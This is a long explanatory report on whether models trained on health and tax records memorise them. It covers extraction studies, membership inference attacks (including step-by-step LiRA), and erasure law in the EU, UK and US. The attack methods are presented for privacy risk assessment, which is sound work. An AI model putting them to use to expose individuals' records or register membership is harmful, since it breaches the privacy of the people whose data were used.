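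GPT-4.1 scored only 4% because it refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. Ahmed and colleagues found that it sometimes refused a request and later complied with the same one. The score is therefore weak evidence of how much of the book the model's weights contain.

### From books to records

Harry Potter is a poor stand-in for a patient's record, because the web holds many copies and quotations of the book and anybody can supply its opening line. A patient's record normally appears once in a dataset, although training may go over it a dozen times, as Comet's did, and linked sources can hold the same event twice. To prompt the model with 50 codes, an attacker must already know 50 events in the patient's history. That rules out most strangers, but not a former partner or an employee of the insurer.

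Records written as free text behave more like books. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven health system. They left the identifiers in to see how many the model would reproduce. It reproduced 3,192: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 places. It repeated 30 consecutive tokens from the notes about 2% of the time with a 50-token prompt and 28% of the time with a 500-token prompt. Before the model was fine-tuned on the notes, its rate with the longer prompts was 7%, so perhaps a quarter of the 28% is stock medical phrasing that it would have produced anyway.

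De-identifying the notes first would have removed most of those names but left some sensitive information. In a sample of 200 outputs, Li and colleagues found 30 identifiers that their detection software had missed and 98 other sensitive details, such as addictions and family relationships. Stopping the training early would also help only partly. In a second model, memorisation had risen sharply by the third or fourth pass through the data, while diagnoses kept improving until the seventh.

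Li's Llama model had 800,000 weights per patient in its fine-tuning data, while Foresight had about four. An agency that fine-tunes a large language model on a few thousand case files therefore runs a much greater risk of having records extracted than one that trains a small model on a whole country's coded records.

### Reciting a record or inferring a trait

Extraction is hard to define for coded records. Fifty words of a novel almost never arise by chance, but hospitals order the same blood tests in the same sequence for thousands of patients. A model can therefore assign a high q to a stretch of record it has never seen, so Cooper's 0.1% threshold would produce false alarms.

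*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between generalizing and memorizing with two patients, both aged 36. If a model predicts tuberculosis for a patient with weight loss and a cough, it is generalizing from the symptoms. If it predicts tuberculosis for a patient with high blood pressure and knee pain, because that patient's training record included the disease, it is repeating memorized data. Both predictions may reveal something the patient wanted to keep private, but removing the patient's record from training would prevent only the second.

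Tonekaboni and colleagues tested EHRMamba2, a model trained on MIMIC-IV, a public dataset of American hospital records. They prompted it with part of a patient's history, after removing any code that directly revealed a sensitive condition. They then sampled many continuations and flagged the patient if the condition appeared in more than 30% of them. They flagged nobody when the prompt contained only the patient's age. For mental illness, they flagged 8 patients when it contained the first 10 codes of the record and 202 when it contained the first 50, of whom about 72% had such a diagnosis.

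Those figures show that the model predicts better when it has more information, which would also be true of a model that had memorised nothing. To test for memorisation, the researchers changed a personal detail in the prompt, such as the patient's age, and ran it again. If a prediction disappears when the patient's age changes from 48 to 49, the model has probably tied it to one person. In the examples they describe, the predictions mostly held for people of similar ages, which suggests the model was using general patterns. In one flagged case, the patient was a 48-year-old who had come to the emergency department after falls, and the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations. Tonekaboni and colleagues saw no relevant clue in the prompt, but the falls may have been one, since heavy drinking is a common cause of them.

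A more direct check is to ask the same questions about patients who were not in the training data. If the model does equally well on them, it is inferring the answers. Morris and colleagues ran this check on web text and found that models trained on large datasets without duplicates completed training passages almost exactly as often as unseen ones, so the successful extractions came from inferring the text.

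### Newer tests on coded and tabular data

In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) compared a model's predictions for patients whose health records it had trained on with its predictions for other patients. They trained a model with 49.5 million weights on the records of 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients and held out the records of others. In the first test, they gave the model up to 400 tokens of a patient's history and had it predict the next 100. Longer histories improved predictions for both groups. The model got at most 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more tokens right for patients it had trained on.

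The second test used 300 patients with depression whose records were in the training data and 300 with depression whose records were not. The researchers prompted the model with the shortest opening that singled out each patient's record. At the model's best stage of training, depression appeared in 16.4% of continuations for the training patients and 16.8% for the others. It also appeared in 11% to 12% of continuations for patients without the diagnosis, so an attacker would have learned almost nothing about a particular person.

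For the third test, Stibbe and colleagues trained a second model after adding a random label, A or B, near the end of each patient's record. Researchers call such planted items canaries. Because the labels were random, the model could predict them better than chance only by memorising them, not by using medical knowledge. Given one training patient labelled A and one labelled B, the model ranked them correctly 54.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For patients outside the training data, the figure was 50%.

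So the model memorised something, but very little, even though it had about 217 weights per patient, far more than it needed to store one letter for each. If every training step used 128 full windows of 2,048 tokens, as the reported settings suggest, it had also been trained on its data about 500 times by then. Each label was one token in a record that averaged well over a thousand, so learning it barely lowered the loss.

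The researchers showed that the test works by trying it on a deliberately extreme case. They trained a model of the same kind on only 1,000 patients, and the test recovered those patients' labels almost perfectly. The model had 49,500 weights per patient, which is closer to the ratio in Li's fine-tuned Llama than in any national model.

Tax and benefit records often come as tables, with one row per person. Capano and Böhler (2026), in *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning*, tested a model that fills in a missing entry after reading some example rows. They fine-tuned it on public datasets, then showed it copies of one row, each with a different possible answer, so that the examples gave no clue to the right one. The model showed moderate signs of having memorised the true answer in 8 of 10 tasks when it was trained on a single dataset, with the same fixed examples, for many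 passes. When training mixed several datasets and reshuffled the examples, only one task still showed the effect.

When a missing table entry could take many values, the model memorised it only if the other columns did not determine it. The tax due on a return is calculated from income and deductions, so a model is unlikely to memorise it. A model is more likely to memorise the amount someone gave to charity, which doesn't follow from anything else on the form.

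*Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) notes that two widely used models of this type, TabPFN and TabICL, need the sensitive example rows, or a version of them, each time they make a prediction. An agency can delete these stored rows as it would in a retrieval system, but until it does, information can also leak through them.

### What a failed attempt shows

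A successful extraction, checked against text the model could not have seen, is strong evidence that the weights contain the record. A failed extraction is much weaker evidence that they don't, because the attacker may have used too short a prompt, as the results for *Beloved* suggest, or met a refusal, as with GPT-4.1. Stibbe and colleagues say their depression test has the same limitation, because the short prompts contained little medical information and the diagnosis may appear in the record after the 1,000 tokens they generated.

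The number of queries also limits what a test can rule out. If 3,000 queries all fail to extract a record, the tester can rule out a q of 0.001 or more at 95% confidence, but that many queries would still miss a record with q = 0.0001 about 74% of the time. Someone who has the record and can see the model's probabilities can calculate q directly, as Cooper and colleagues did, but only for the prompts they think to try.

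The same arithmetic applies to people. If testers pick 3,000 patients at random and can't extract any of their records, the records of up to 0.1% of all patients could still be extractable, which would be 57,000 people in Foresight's data. Records can also leave traces that extraction misses. In some of their experiments, Morris and colleagues extracted nothing but could still tell quite accurately which passages the model had trained on (see the next section).

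Random samples are also likely to miss the people Feldman's argument concerns, so Tonekaboni and colleagues tested some of them separately. They flagged nobody among patients over 85, who made up about 5% of the dataset. They also prompted the model with a patient's age and a diagnosis or procedure that appeared only once in the training data. Two of these prompts led the model to a sensitive condition, but the codes, one for dependence on sedatives and one for a mild manic episode, came close to stating the condition themselves. These results are reassuring for one model of one hospital dataset, but they don't settle the matter for a national dataset, which contains many more such rare patients to check.

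## Can an outsider tell whether a person's record was used?

Membership inference means judging from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. It is a more modest goal than extraction because the attacker already has the record and only wants to know whether it was used. Even strong attacks do only moderately better than guessing against large language models that processed each text about once, but when a model has been fine-tuned on a few thousand documents, they can identify most of them. This difference matters to governments because small, specialised datasets are often the ones in which a person's inclusion is secret.

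### A game with a coin flip

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines a membership inference attack as a game. One player draws a set of records from a population, trains a model on them and flips a coin. On heads she picks a record from the training set, and on tails she picks a fresh one from the same population. She gives the record to the attacker, who can query the model and draw other records from the population. The attacker then guesses whether the record came from the training set. Both kinds of record come from the same population, so an attacker who is right more than half the time must be learning something from the model.

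Training lowers a model's loss on the training records, so in the simplest attack, the attacker answers "in" whenever a record's loss is low. But some records are easy for any model, and others are hard. A healthy 30-year-old with one vaccination and no illnesses will have a low loss whether or not the model trained on her record, while Mei Lin's sudden heart failure may have a high loss even if the model trained on it. Carlini and colleagues tried this attack on a model that classifies small photographs, and it was right about 60% of the time. Among the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, where the attack should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time.

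### The likelihood-ratio attack

The same researchers designed the likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, which allows for how hard each record is to predict. To test Mei Lin's record, an attacker would go through these steps:

1. Collect records like those in the training data and train many reference models on random samples of them, copying the target model's design. Half the samples include Mei Lin's record and half do not.
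2. Get from each reference model the probability p that it gives to what really happened to her, and convert it to φ = log(p / (1 − p)). This puts the values on a scale where they roughly follow a bell curve.
3. Fit one bell curve to the values from models trained with her record, and another to the values from models trained without it. Each curve has a mean μ and a variance σ².
4. Get φ from the target model in the same way, and divide the height of the "in" curve at that point by the height of the "out" curve:

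Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ; μ_out, σ²_out)

5. Answer "in" if Λ is above a chosen threshold.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that models trained with her record give her heart failure an average φ of −2 (a probability of 12%), and models trained without it give −3 (5%). Both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the target model gives −2.1, the "in" curve is about five times as high as the "out" curve at that point. For a model that predicts whole sequences, the attacker can use the loss on the entire record instead of the φ for one outcome.

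Carlini and colleagues used up to 256 reference models, which is practical when each takes six minutes to train. The Foresight model took 768 processor-hours to train, so 256 copies would take nearly 200,000. The attacker would also need millions of similar patient records, which hardly anybody outside the NHS has. A version of LiRA that needs less computation uses only models trained without the target's record, so the same set of reference models can be used to test any number of people's records.

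### Two error rates, and what a flag is worth

The true positive rate is the share of members (records in the training data) that an attack correctly flags. The false positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags by mistake. Raising the threshold for flagging a record lowers both rates. Researchers often summarize an attack's performance by its AUC, the probability that the attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

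Average accuracy can make a dangerous attack look harmless. Carlini and colleagues imagine two attacks with the same average accuracy. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random for the rest, while attack B is right 50.05% of the time about anybody. On a register of 10,000 people, A would expose ten with certainty and B would expose nobody. The researchers therefore recommend reporting the share of members an attack identifies at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. At that rate, LiRA identified 8.4% of the members in the photograph test and the simple loss attack identified none, although their average accuracies differed by only four percentage points.

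Even a low false positive rate produces many mistakes when members are rare. Suppose an agency trains a model on a register of 10,000 people in a country of 57 million, and an attack catches 10% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate. An attacker who tests the whole population will flag about 1,000 people on the register and 57,000 who are not. Under 2% of those flagged are members. In general,

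precision = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

where p is the share of the people tested who are in the training data, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates.

In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) use this formula to argue that such attacks are a weak threat. They count an attack as reliable only if its precision reaches 95% when 10% of the people tested are members. The hypothetical attack above would narrowly fail this test, with a precision of 92%.

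That standard seems too strict for a government register, because few attackers would test a whole country. If an insurer had 200 applicants, 20 of them on the register, the invented attack would flag about two of the 20 and usually nobody else. Someone who only wants a reason to turn an applicant down doesn't need 95% certainty either. A flag multiplies the odds that a person is on the register by 100, so the attacker's confidence after a flag depends on how likely they thought it was beforehand.

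### Large language models

Early attacks performed poorly. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran five attacks on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion weights and public training data. AUC stayed below 0.6 for every kind of text except computer code. One reason was that the models were trained on an enormous dataset but went through it only about once. Another was that text outside the training data overlapped with text in it. About a third of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia articles outside the training data also appeared somewhere in it. Routine medical records must overlap heavily too, but developers of health models tend to make more passes over their data, as Comet's did.

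Some earlier attacks seemed to do much better, often because the test was flawed. WikiMIA, a widely used test set, took its members from Wikipedia pages written before 2017 and its non-members from pages written after the start of 2023. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built a classifier that used only which words a page contained and never queried a language model. It found 94.7% of the members at a 5% false positive rate, while the best published attack found 43.2%. Similar "blind" methods beat the published attacks on seven other test sets. A third review titled *SoK*, on membership inference, found that the words that best separated WikiMIA's members from its non-members were mostly years.

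A health agency could easily make the same mistake. Foresight's data end in December 2023, so a tester might use records from 2024 as the non-members. Those records would include new drugs and vaccines that distinguish them from the earlier ones, so the test would seem to succeed even if the model had retained nothing about any individual.

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by testing models partway through training. The members were texts the model had already trained on, and the non-members were texts still in the queue. The developers had shuffled the queue, so the two groups did not differ systematically in any other way. On Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, none of the six attacks had an AUC significantly above chance.

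Those attacks did not use large sets of reference models, which left open whether a stronger attack would succeed. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by training more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights and running LiRA with 128 reference models per attack. When the models had gone through their data once, as is usual, AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, and larger models were not consistently easier to attack. For a model with 140 million weights, AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. The earlier attacks had therefore missed a real but modest signal. The verdict on a text could also change with the random order of the training data.

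Hayes and colleagues also looked at the 1,000 texts with the highest scores. Of these, 713 were in the training data, compared with about 500 expected from guessing. Yet extracting any of them was impractical, because even the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

The most carefully controlled test so far is in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026). Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues repeated a late stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, but replaced a small share of the text with one document chosen at random from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents. The institute's version had trained on the same data apart from these replacements, so it was an almost ideal reference model, better than any real attacker could have.

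With that reference, the attack had an AUC of 0.767 for documents the model had processed once. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught only 3.8% of them, or 8.8% with a refined score that allowed for random variation within each document. If 0.2% of the documents tested had been used in training, more than 99% of the documents the basic attack flagged would be false alarms.

Repetition made a large difference. For scientific papers, the share caught rose from 6% after one exposure to 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight. These figures are rough because Banaei and colleagues had only about 100 pairs for each level of repetition. The increase looks worrying for health models trained on each record a dozen times. But Stibbe and colleagues' hospital model barely learned its planted labels after hundreds of passes, though a test of whole records might have found more.

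Testing documents as a group is much easier than testing one. Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the group. An agency might use this method to check whether a developer had trained on its dataset, but it would need very similar records that the developer had certainly not used. Without them, a tester could easily mistake a model that had trained on patients like Mei Lin for one that had trained on her. In the study, the model had become better at predicting scientific papers it had never processed because it had trained on similar ones, and this effect was nearly twice as large as the effect of training on the paper itself.

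### Fine-tuned, medical and tabular models

Fine-tuning usually involves several passes over a small dataset, which gives an attacker a much stronger signal. The attacker may also have the public model that the developer started from, which can serve as a reference. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes an attack that uses both advantages. It considers only the places in a text where the fine-tuned model's top prediction for the next token is wrong. If the text was in the training data, fine-tuning will usually have raised the probability of the correct token even there. The attacker divides the sum of the increases in probability by the sum of the decreases. This takes one run of each model and no training.

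The researchers fine-tuned models on news text both in the ordinary way, which adjusts all the weights, and by low-rank adaptation, which trains only a small add-on. The table gives the share of training texts correctly identified as such at a 1% false positive rate.

| Model | All weights | Low-rank adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion weights) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

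An agency that fine-tunes a language model on case files can therefore greatly lower this risk by choosing low-rank adaptation, though the reduction is smaller with a large model. The base rate still limits what an attacker can do. At a 0.1% false positive rate, the attack caught 33.1% of the fully fine-tuned GPT-2's members. If it did as well on the register of 10,000, a search of the whole country would still flag about 17 non-members for every member.

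There is less evidence on medical models. Tonekaboni and colleagues also tried membership inference on EHRMamba2, their model of hospital records. They scored each patient by the least probable tokens in the record, without a reference model, and found no statistically significant difference between patients in the training data and others. In the OLMo experiment, an attack of that kind had an AUC of only 0.527, although an attack using the ideal reference detected more. The EHRMamba2 result is therefore reassuring about casual attackers, but it is little evidence that the model would resist a determined one.

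Anyone testing medical data must also decide what counts as one record. *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (2026) concerns models trained on heart traces, which developers cut into many short, similar windows. Testing one window would be meaningless, so the attack produces one score per patient. Tax records are similar because a person may have filed ten annual returns. Pooling ten documents raised the AUC in the OLMo experiment from 0.767 to 0.949. Pooling ten returns from one person would probably raise it less, because the returns repeat much of the same information.

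For models trained on tables, an outsider's success depends heavily on how well the developer prevents overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples more closely than new ones. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) tested LiRA on models trained on shopping records. It identified 4.5% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate, but only 0.8% after they applied standard measures against overfitting, which lowered the model's accuracy by less than two points. The version of LiRA that needs less computation identified only 0.5% even without those measures. These figures also assume that the attacker sets the threshold using the target model's own scores. A real attacker has to estimate the threshold from reference models, which often produced more false positives in the researchers' tests on images.

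Models that keep example rows for use at prediction time are far more exposed. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* reports that tests on TabPFN and TabICL could tell with nearly 100% accuracy whether the most vulnerable record was among the rows. Most records will be harder to detect. *TabPATE* (2026) found some leakage even when the attacker could see only the model's final answers, without probabilities.

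Releasing synthetic data instead of a model doesn't necessarily hide whose records were in the original data. The attack in *MIA-EPT* (2025) needs only the synthetic table. The attacker trains small models on it to predict each column from the others, then checks how well they predict a real person's entries. The attack detected people whose records were used, even at low false positive rates.

### When being on the list is the secret

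If a dataset covers everyone, learning that a person is in it reveals nothing. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer give the example of a national census. Foresight's training data comes close to this, so finding a patient in it would show little more than that she had used the health service in England. Her absence could reveal more, since it might mean she had opted out of sharing her GP record.

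Full coverage does help an attacker who wants to learn a missing detail. Someone who knows most of Mei Lin's history could write two versions of her record, with and without a particular diagnosis, and test which looks more like one used in training. If the dataset is partial, a match might belong to another patient with the same history. Jebreel and colleagues point out that the attacker can rule this out only if the data cover the whole population and nobody else shares the details the attacker already knows. The attacker would also need a test accurate enough to tell two nearly identical records apart.

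Selective registers are different because inclusion in one is itself sensitive. The first Foresight model was trained partly on a London trust's notes on people with serious mental illness, so anyone who could show that a person's notes were among them would have learned that the person had been a patient there. A tax model fitted to audit results is trained only on people the agency has audited, so showing that a person's record was used would reveal that they had been audited. Inclusion would be similarly revealing for a model trained only on benefit claimants or on patients with one disease.

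Tonekaboni and colleagues argue that detecting membership is not by itself a privacy risk, especially when the training data are de-identified. That is reasonable for a general hospital dataset, but not for a register of people with HIV. The attacker starts with a named person's details, so removing names from the training data does not protect that person.

Selective registers also tend to be small, and agencies with little data have good reason to fine-tune an existing model. Membership inference may therefore work best on models trained on the records of the people with most to lose from it. Suppose a health service trains a model on the whole population's records and then fine-tunes a copy on those of 10,000 cancer patients. Only membership of the second dataset reveals a diagnosis, and an attacker who can query both models can compare them as Ilić and colleagues did.

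An attacker needs both the person's record and access to the model, which protects people in practice. NHS England keeps Foresight in a secure data environment, where only approved researchers can use it. The record is often easier to get than access to the model. Mortgage lenders, for example, routinely collect applicants' tax returns. If a tax agency fine-tuned a language model on audited returns and let outsiders see the model's output probabilities, a lender could test which of its applicants the agency had probably audited.

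## What does the law require when records must be withdrawn?

Legislators wrote most privacy laws with files and databases in mind. In Britain and the EU, people can sometimes have stored records erased, while American law mainly controls who may see them. The law less often requires anyone to change or delete a trained model. When it does, it is usually because someone could still extract personal data from the model or because a regulator has ordered its deletion after unlawful training. People have less control over records they had to hand over than over data they gave by consent, because several exceptions cover the kind of work public bodies do.

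### Erasure and its exceptions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK kept in nearly the same form after Brexit, gives people a right to erasure. Mei Lin could use it if her insurer no longer needed her data for its original purpose, if the insurer used the data unlawfully, or if she objected and the insurer had no overriding reason to continue. She could also use it after withdrawing consent, but public bodies rarely rely on consent. They usually process records because a law requires them to or because a public task depends on it.

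Both of those grounds are also exceptions to the right, so Mei Lin can't make the insurer erase a claim that it still has to pay. But the exception covers only processing that is necessary for the task, and it is debatable whether training a model on her record is necessary. The insurer could argue that it needs complete data to plan its services, and she could reply that the forecasts would be just as good without her record.

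Another exception covers scientific research and statistics if erasure would make the work impossible or seriously impair it. Removing one patient out of 57 million would not seriously impair the model's accuracy. But if every erasure meant repeating a long training run, a developer could argue that a stream of requests would end the project. That argument would most help developers who had made no provision for withdrawal. The ICO's *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* (2024) deals with building people's rights into generative models, and a developer that ignored those rights at the design stage is in a weak position to argue later that erasure is too difficult.

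People have only a weak right to object when a public body uses their data for research. Under the GDPR, they can't object to research that is necessary for a public-interest task, and UK law adds an exemption where objections would seriously impair the research. This right is separate from the NHS opt-outs in dispute over Foresight, which are health service policies.

When an agency erases a record, it must tell everyone it passed the record to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A developer that receives the notice has to deal with the copy in its training files, but it has to deal with the model only if the model holds personal data.

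### When a model counts as personal data

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, published *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* in December 2024. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training set, including by probabilistic methods, or obtain such data by querying the model, even by accident. Regulators must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and judge each model individually, using the developer's documentation.

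The fine-tuned Llama that reproduced 901 patients' names would clearly not count as anonymous. The hospital model that Stibbe and colleagues tested is much more likely to, because its predictions were barely better for patients in its training data than for others. Most models will be harder to judge. The EDPB requires the likelihood of obtaining personal data from a model to be "insignificant" but sets no figure, and a model that is safe for nearly everyone may still have memorised a few patients with very rare histories. The answer also depends on access. An attack that is realistic against a public chatbot may be unrealistic against a model in a secure data environment, so the same weights could count as personal data in the first setting and as anonymous in the second.

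The opinion also covers models that a developer trained unlawfully. Suppose a health ministry trains one on records it had no right to use:

- If the model retains personal data and the ministry goes on using it, regulators decide case by case how far the original breach makes the later use unlawful.
- If a hospital takes over the same model, regulators will ask whether the hospital checked how it was made. The check should cover where the data came from and whether a regulator or court had already found a breach. It should be more thorough where the use is riskier.
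- If the ministry makes the model anonymous first, and can show that running it involves no personal data, the GDPR no longer applies to its use. The EDPB considers that the earlier breach should not then affect it.

The third outcome gives developers a strong reason to claim anonymity, since a ministry could break the law in training and still keep what it gained. It would still face penalties for the training itself. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* notes that regulators can impose fines, temporary limits, or erasure of the unlawfully processed data. Under the opinion, if erasing part of the dataset isn't possible, a regulator may order the erasure of the whole dataset or the model, provided that is proportionate. In judging proportionality, the regulator can consider whether retraining would fix the problem.

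Such an order is the clearest way under European law to get a model deleted. A regulator can issue one only after finding a breach, and a patient who has simply changed her mind can't demand one. The EDPB's opinions also aren't binding in the UK, where the ICO has to reach its own view.

### Opting out of the European Health Data Space

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) created the European Health Data Space, a common system for sharing health records. Most of its rules on reuse start to apply in March 2029. Permitted reuses include training, testing and evaluating algorithms, such as AI systems. A developer applies to a national health data access body for a permit, then works on the records in a secure environment. The permit can last up to ten years and be extended once for up to ten more.

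Patients do not have to agree first, but they can opt out. *D8.1 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on implementing opt-out* (Misek, Bencze and colleagues, 2026), an EU-funded guide with no legal force, explains that anyone can do so at any time, without giving a reason, and can later change their mind. The opt-out does not automatically follow a patient across borders, so a Belgian treated in France may have to opt out there too.

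Under Article 71, a patient's opt-out prevents the use of their records under permits that the access body grants afterward, but expressly does not affect earlier permits. If Mei Lin lived in the EU and opted out in June 2030, a developer granted a ten-year permit that May could continue training models on her record until 2040. A developer granted a permit in July could not use her record, provided that it could be identified in the dataset.

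Governments can also narrow the opt-out. In its summary of the compromise that led to the regulation, the Council of the European Union describes exceptions for certain public purposes and for scientific research that public bodies, or others acting for them, carry out for important reasons of public interest. These exceptions must be proportionate. A national model of disease built by or for a health ministry could qualify.

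When a permit ends, the access body must delete the records from the secure environment within six months. Users may take only non-personal data out of the environment, so a developer who wants to take a model's weights out must show that they contain no personal data. If the developer succeeds, it can keep the model after all the training records are deleted, including those of people who have since opted out. Whether the weights are anonymous also determines whether anyone can later demand changes to the model.

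### What the ICO obtained from ten developers

In October 2026 the ICO published the results of two years' scrutiny of companies that train foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, reports that the ICO chose 11 companies based on their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the UK market and their use of riskier training data. Ten made or promised changes: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The ICO paused its work with the eleventh, xAI, when it opened a formal investigation into the company's Grok chatbot.

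*Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) lists four things the ICO asks of these developers: a lawful basis for training, meaningful transparency, safeguards that materially reduce risk, and enabling people to exercise their rights. The ICO obtained "stronger mechanisms" for people to exercise their rights over training data, according to DIGIT's *ICO secures better data protection from AI developers* (2026), but that could mean anything from a clearer objection form to real removal. The examples in Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* involve providing information rather than removing anyone's data from a trained model. Anthropic explained to non-users why it processes their data at each stage of development, and Apple promised fuller documents on its purposes and filters.

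The ICO also conceded that current training practices make it technically hard to comply with UK data protection law, and said it was raising the problem with the government. This could lead to better technical methods or a looser law. *Mind the gap*, Jameson's comparison of the British and EU positions, notes that none of the GDPR's conditions for using sensitive categories of data, such as health data, fits general model development neatly.

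These companies train mostly on web text and licensed material, so their commitments don't directly cover tax or hospital files. The commitments matter to an agency that fine-tunes one of the companies' models, because the agency has to handle withdrawals from its own dataset but depends on the company for withdrawals from the original training data.

### American law: who may see the records

The US Privacy Act of 1974 contains no general right to erasure. Citizens and permanent residents can see the records a federal agency holds on them and ask it to correct errors. The agency needs a person's written consent to disclose a record to outsiders, unless a listed exception applies. The broadest exception covers any "routine use" that is compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected and that the agency has announced in the Federal Register. An agency that wanted to give records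 to an AI developer would probably try to rely on this exception.

The Privacy Act covers records that an agency retrieves by a person's name, number or other identifier. A training file that staff search by taxpayer number fits that definition, but a model's weights probably don't, because nobody can look up a person's entry in them by taxpayer number. Challenges under the Act therefore tend to be about who had access to the data, as in the case over personnel records at the Office of Personnel Management.

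Tax returns have stronger protection. Section 6103 of the tax code makes returns and "return information" confidential unless the code allows a disclosure, and breaking the rule can be a crime. IRS staff may use returns for tax administration, which would include training a model to choose returns for audit. The IRS may also share returns with contractors for the same purpose, and taxpayers have no right to withdraw their returns from either use.

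Section 6103 does not cover data that cannot be associated with a particular taxpayer, directly or indirectly. In Church of Scientology v. IRS (1987), the Supreme Court held that removing names from a return does not by itself meet that condition, so de-identified returns in a training file are likely to remain confidential. For the model's weights, the question is whether anyone can connect what they contain to a particular taxpayer, which is close to the EDPB's test. If the model could output the canal-boat owner's royalties, it would be hard to argue that it contains no return information.

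The section also contains something close to a withdrawal procedure. A state tax agency that has finished with information from the IRS must either return it with any copies, or make it undisclosable and report in writing how it did so. Congress was thinking of paper and tapes, and it is unsettled whether model weights trained on the returns count as a copy. IRS security rules treat information that a recipient derives from federal tax data as tax data, which supports counting as copies at least those models that have memorised some of it.

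In its February AI policy, the IRS (2026) tells project teams to comply with section 6103 and the Privacy Act. It also requires an inventory of the data used to develop and test AI, and says there should be ways to deactivate applications whose performance or results are inconsistent with their intended use. A team could satisfy that last provision by switching a model off while keeping its weights.

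Health records fall under the privacy rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which applies to most care providers and to insurers, including Medicare. Patients can ask for corrections but not for erasure. They can revoke an authorisation to use their records for research, but this doesn't affect what the provider has already done in reliance on it, so a model trained before the revocation would normally be unaffected. When a contract ends, contractors must return or destroy patients' data if that is feasible. If it isn't, they must keep protecting the data and use it only for the purposes that make return or destruction infeasible. These duties no longer apply once records are de-identified, so HIPAA gives patients no say over records like those used to train Comet.

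### What agencies can put in contracts

Because American statutes contain little about AI models, an agency's best protection may be its contract with the developer. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued M-25-22, a memo on buying AI, which told agencies to include certain terms in their contracts. These terms must permanently prohibit vendors from using non-public agency data, or outputs made from them, to further train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. The rule applies to contracts that agencies put out to tender from about October 2025.

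If a vendor complies with the memo's ban, residents' data never influence the model it sells to other customers, so there is nothing to withdraw from that model. However, an agency can consent to the training, or have a vendor train a model for the agency's sole use. The memo doesn't cover national security systems, so it would not restrict the Pentagon's plan to let companies train on classified data. It also doesn't specify what should happen to a model that a vendor trains in breach of the ban. A contract could require the vendor to delete such a model and its derivatives, and to give the agency access to the training logs.

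A later memo, M-26-04 of December 2025, adds requirements for language models that agencies buy, but according to the IRS policy, the memo is about ideological bias in the models' outputs.

### Records that the agency must keep

Government agencies often can't erase all the data they hold on a person, whereas companies usually can. US federal agencies may destroy records only under schedules that the national archivist has approved, and British public bodies must select and preserve records of lasting value under the Public Records Act. English GP practices normally keep a patient's record until ten years after death. Tax agencies need old returns to settle disputes, and European agencies can keep them under the GDPR's exceptions for legal obligations, legal claims and public archives.

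A person who withdraws from an AI project usually withdraws permission for one use, and the original record stays where it was. Mei Lin's insurer would have to delete the training copy of her record and mark the original so that staff left it out of the next copy. The mark is also personal data, and the insurer must keep it. If the insurer erased every trace of her request, staff would include her record again the next time they prepared the training data.

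Under the GDPR, a person who objects to the use of their data can require the organisation to restrict the data while it considers the objection. The organisation may then store the data but do little else with them. The same idea can apply to a model. Suppose a benefits agency used a fraud model to refuse 2,000 claims and then learned that it had trained the model unlawfully. The people who lost their claims might need the model and its training data as evidence that the refusals were wrong. Instead of destroying that evidence, the agency could take the model out of service at once and keep a sealed copy until the appeals were over.

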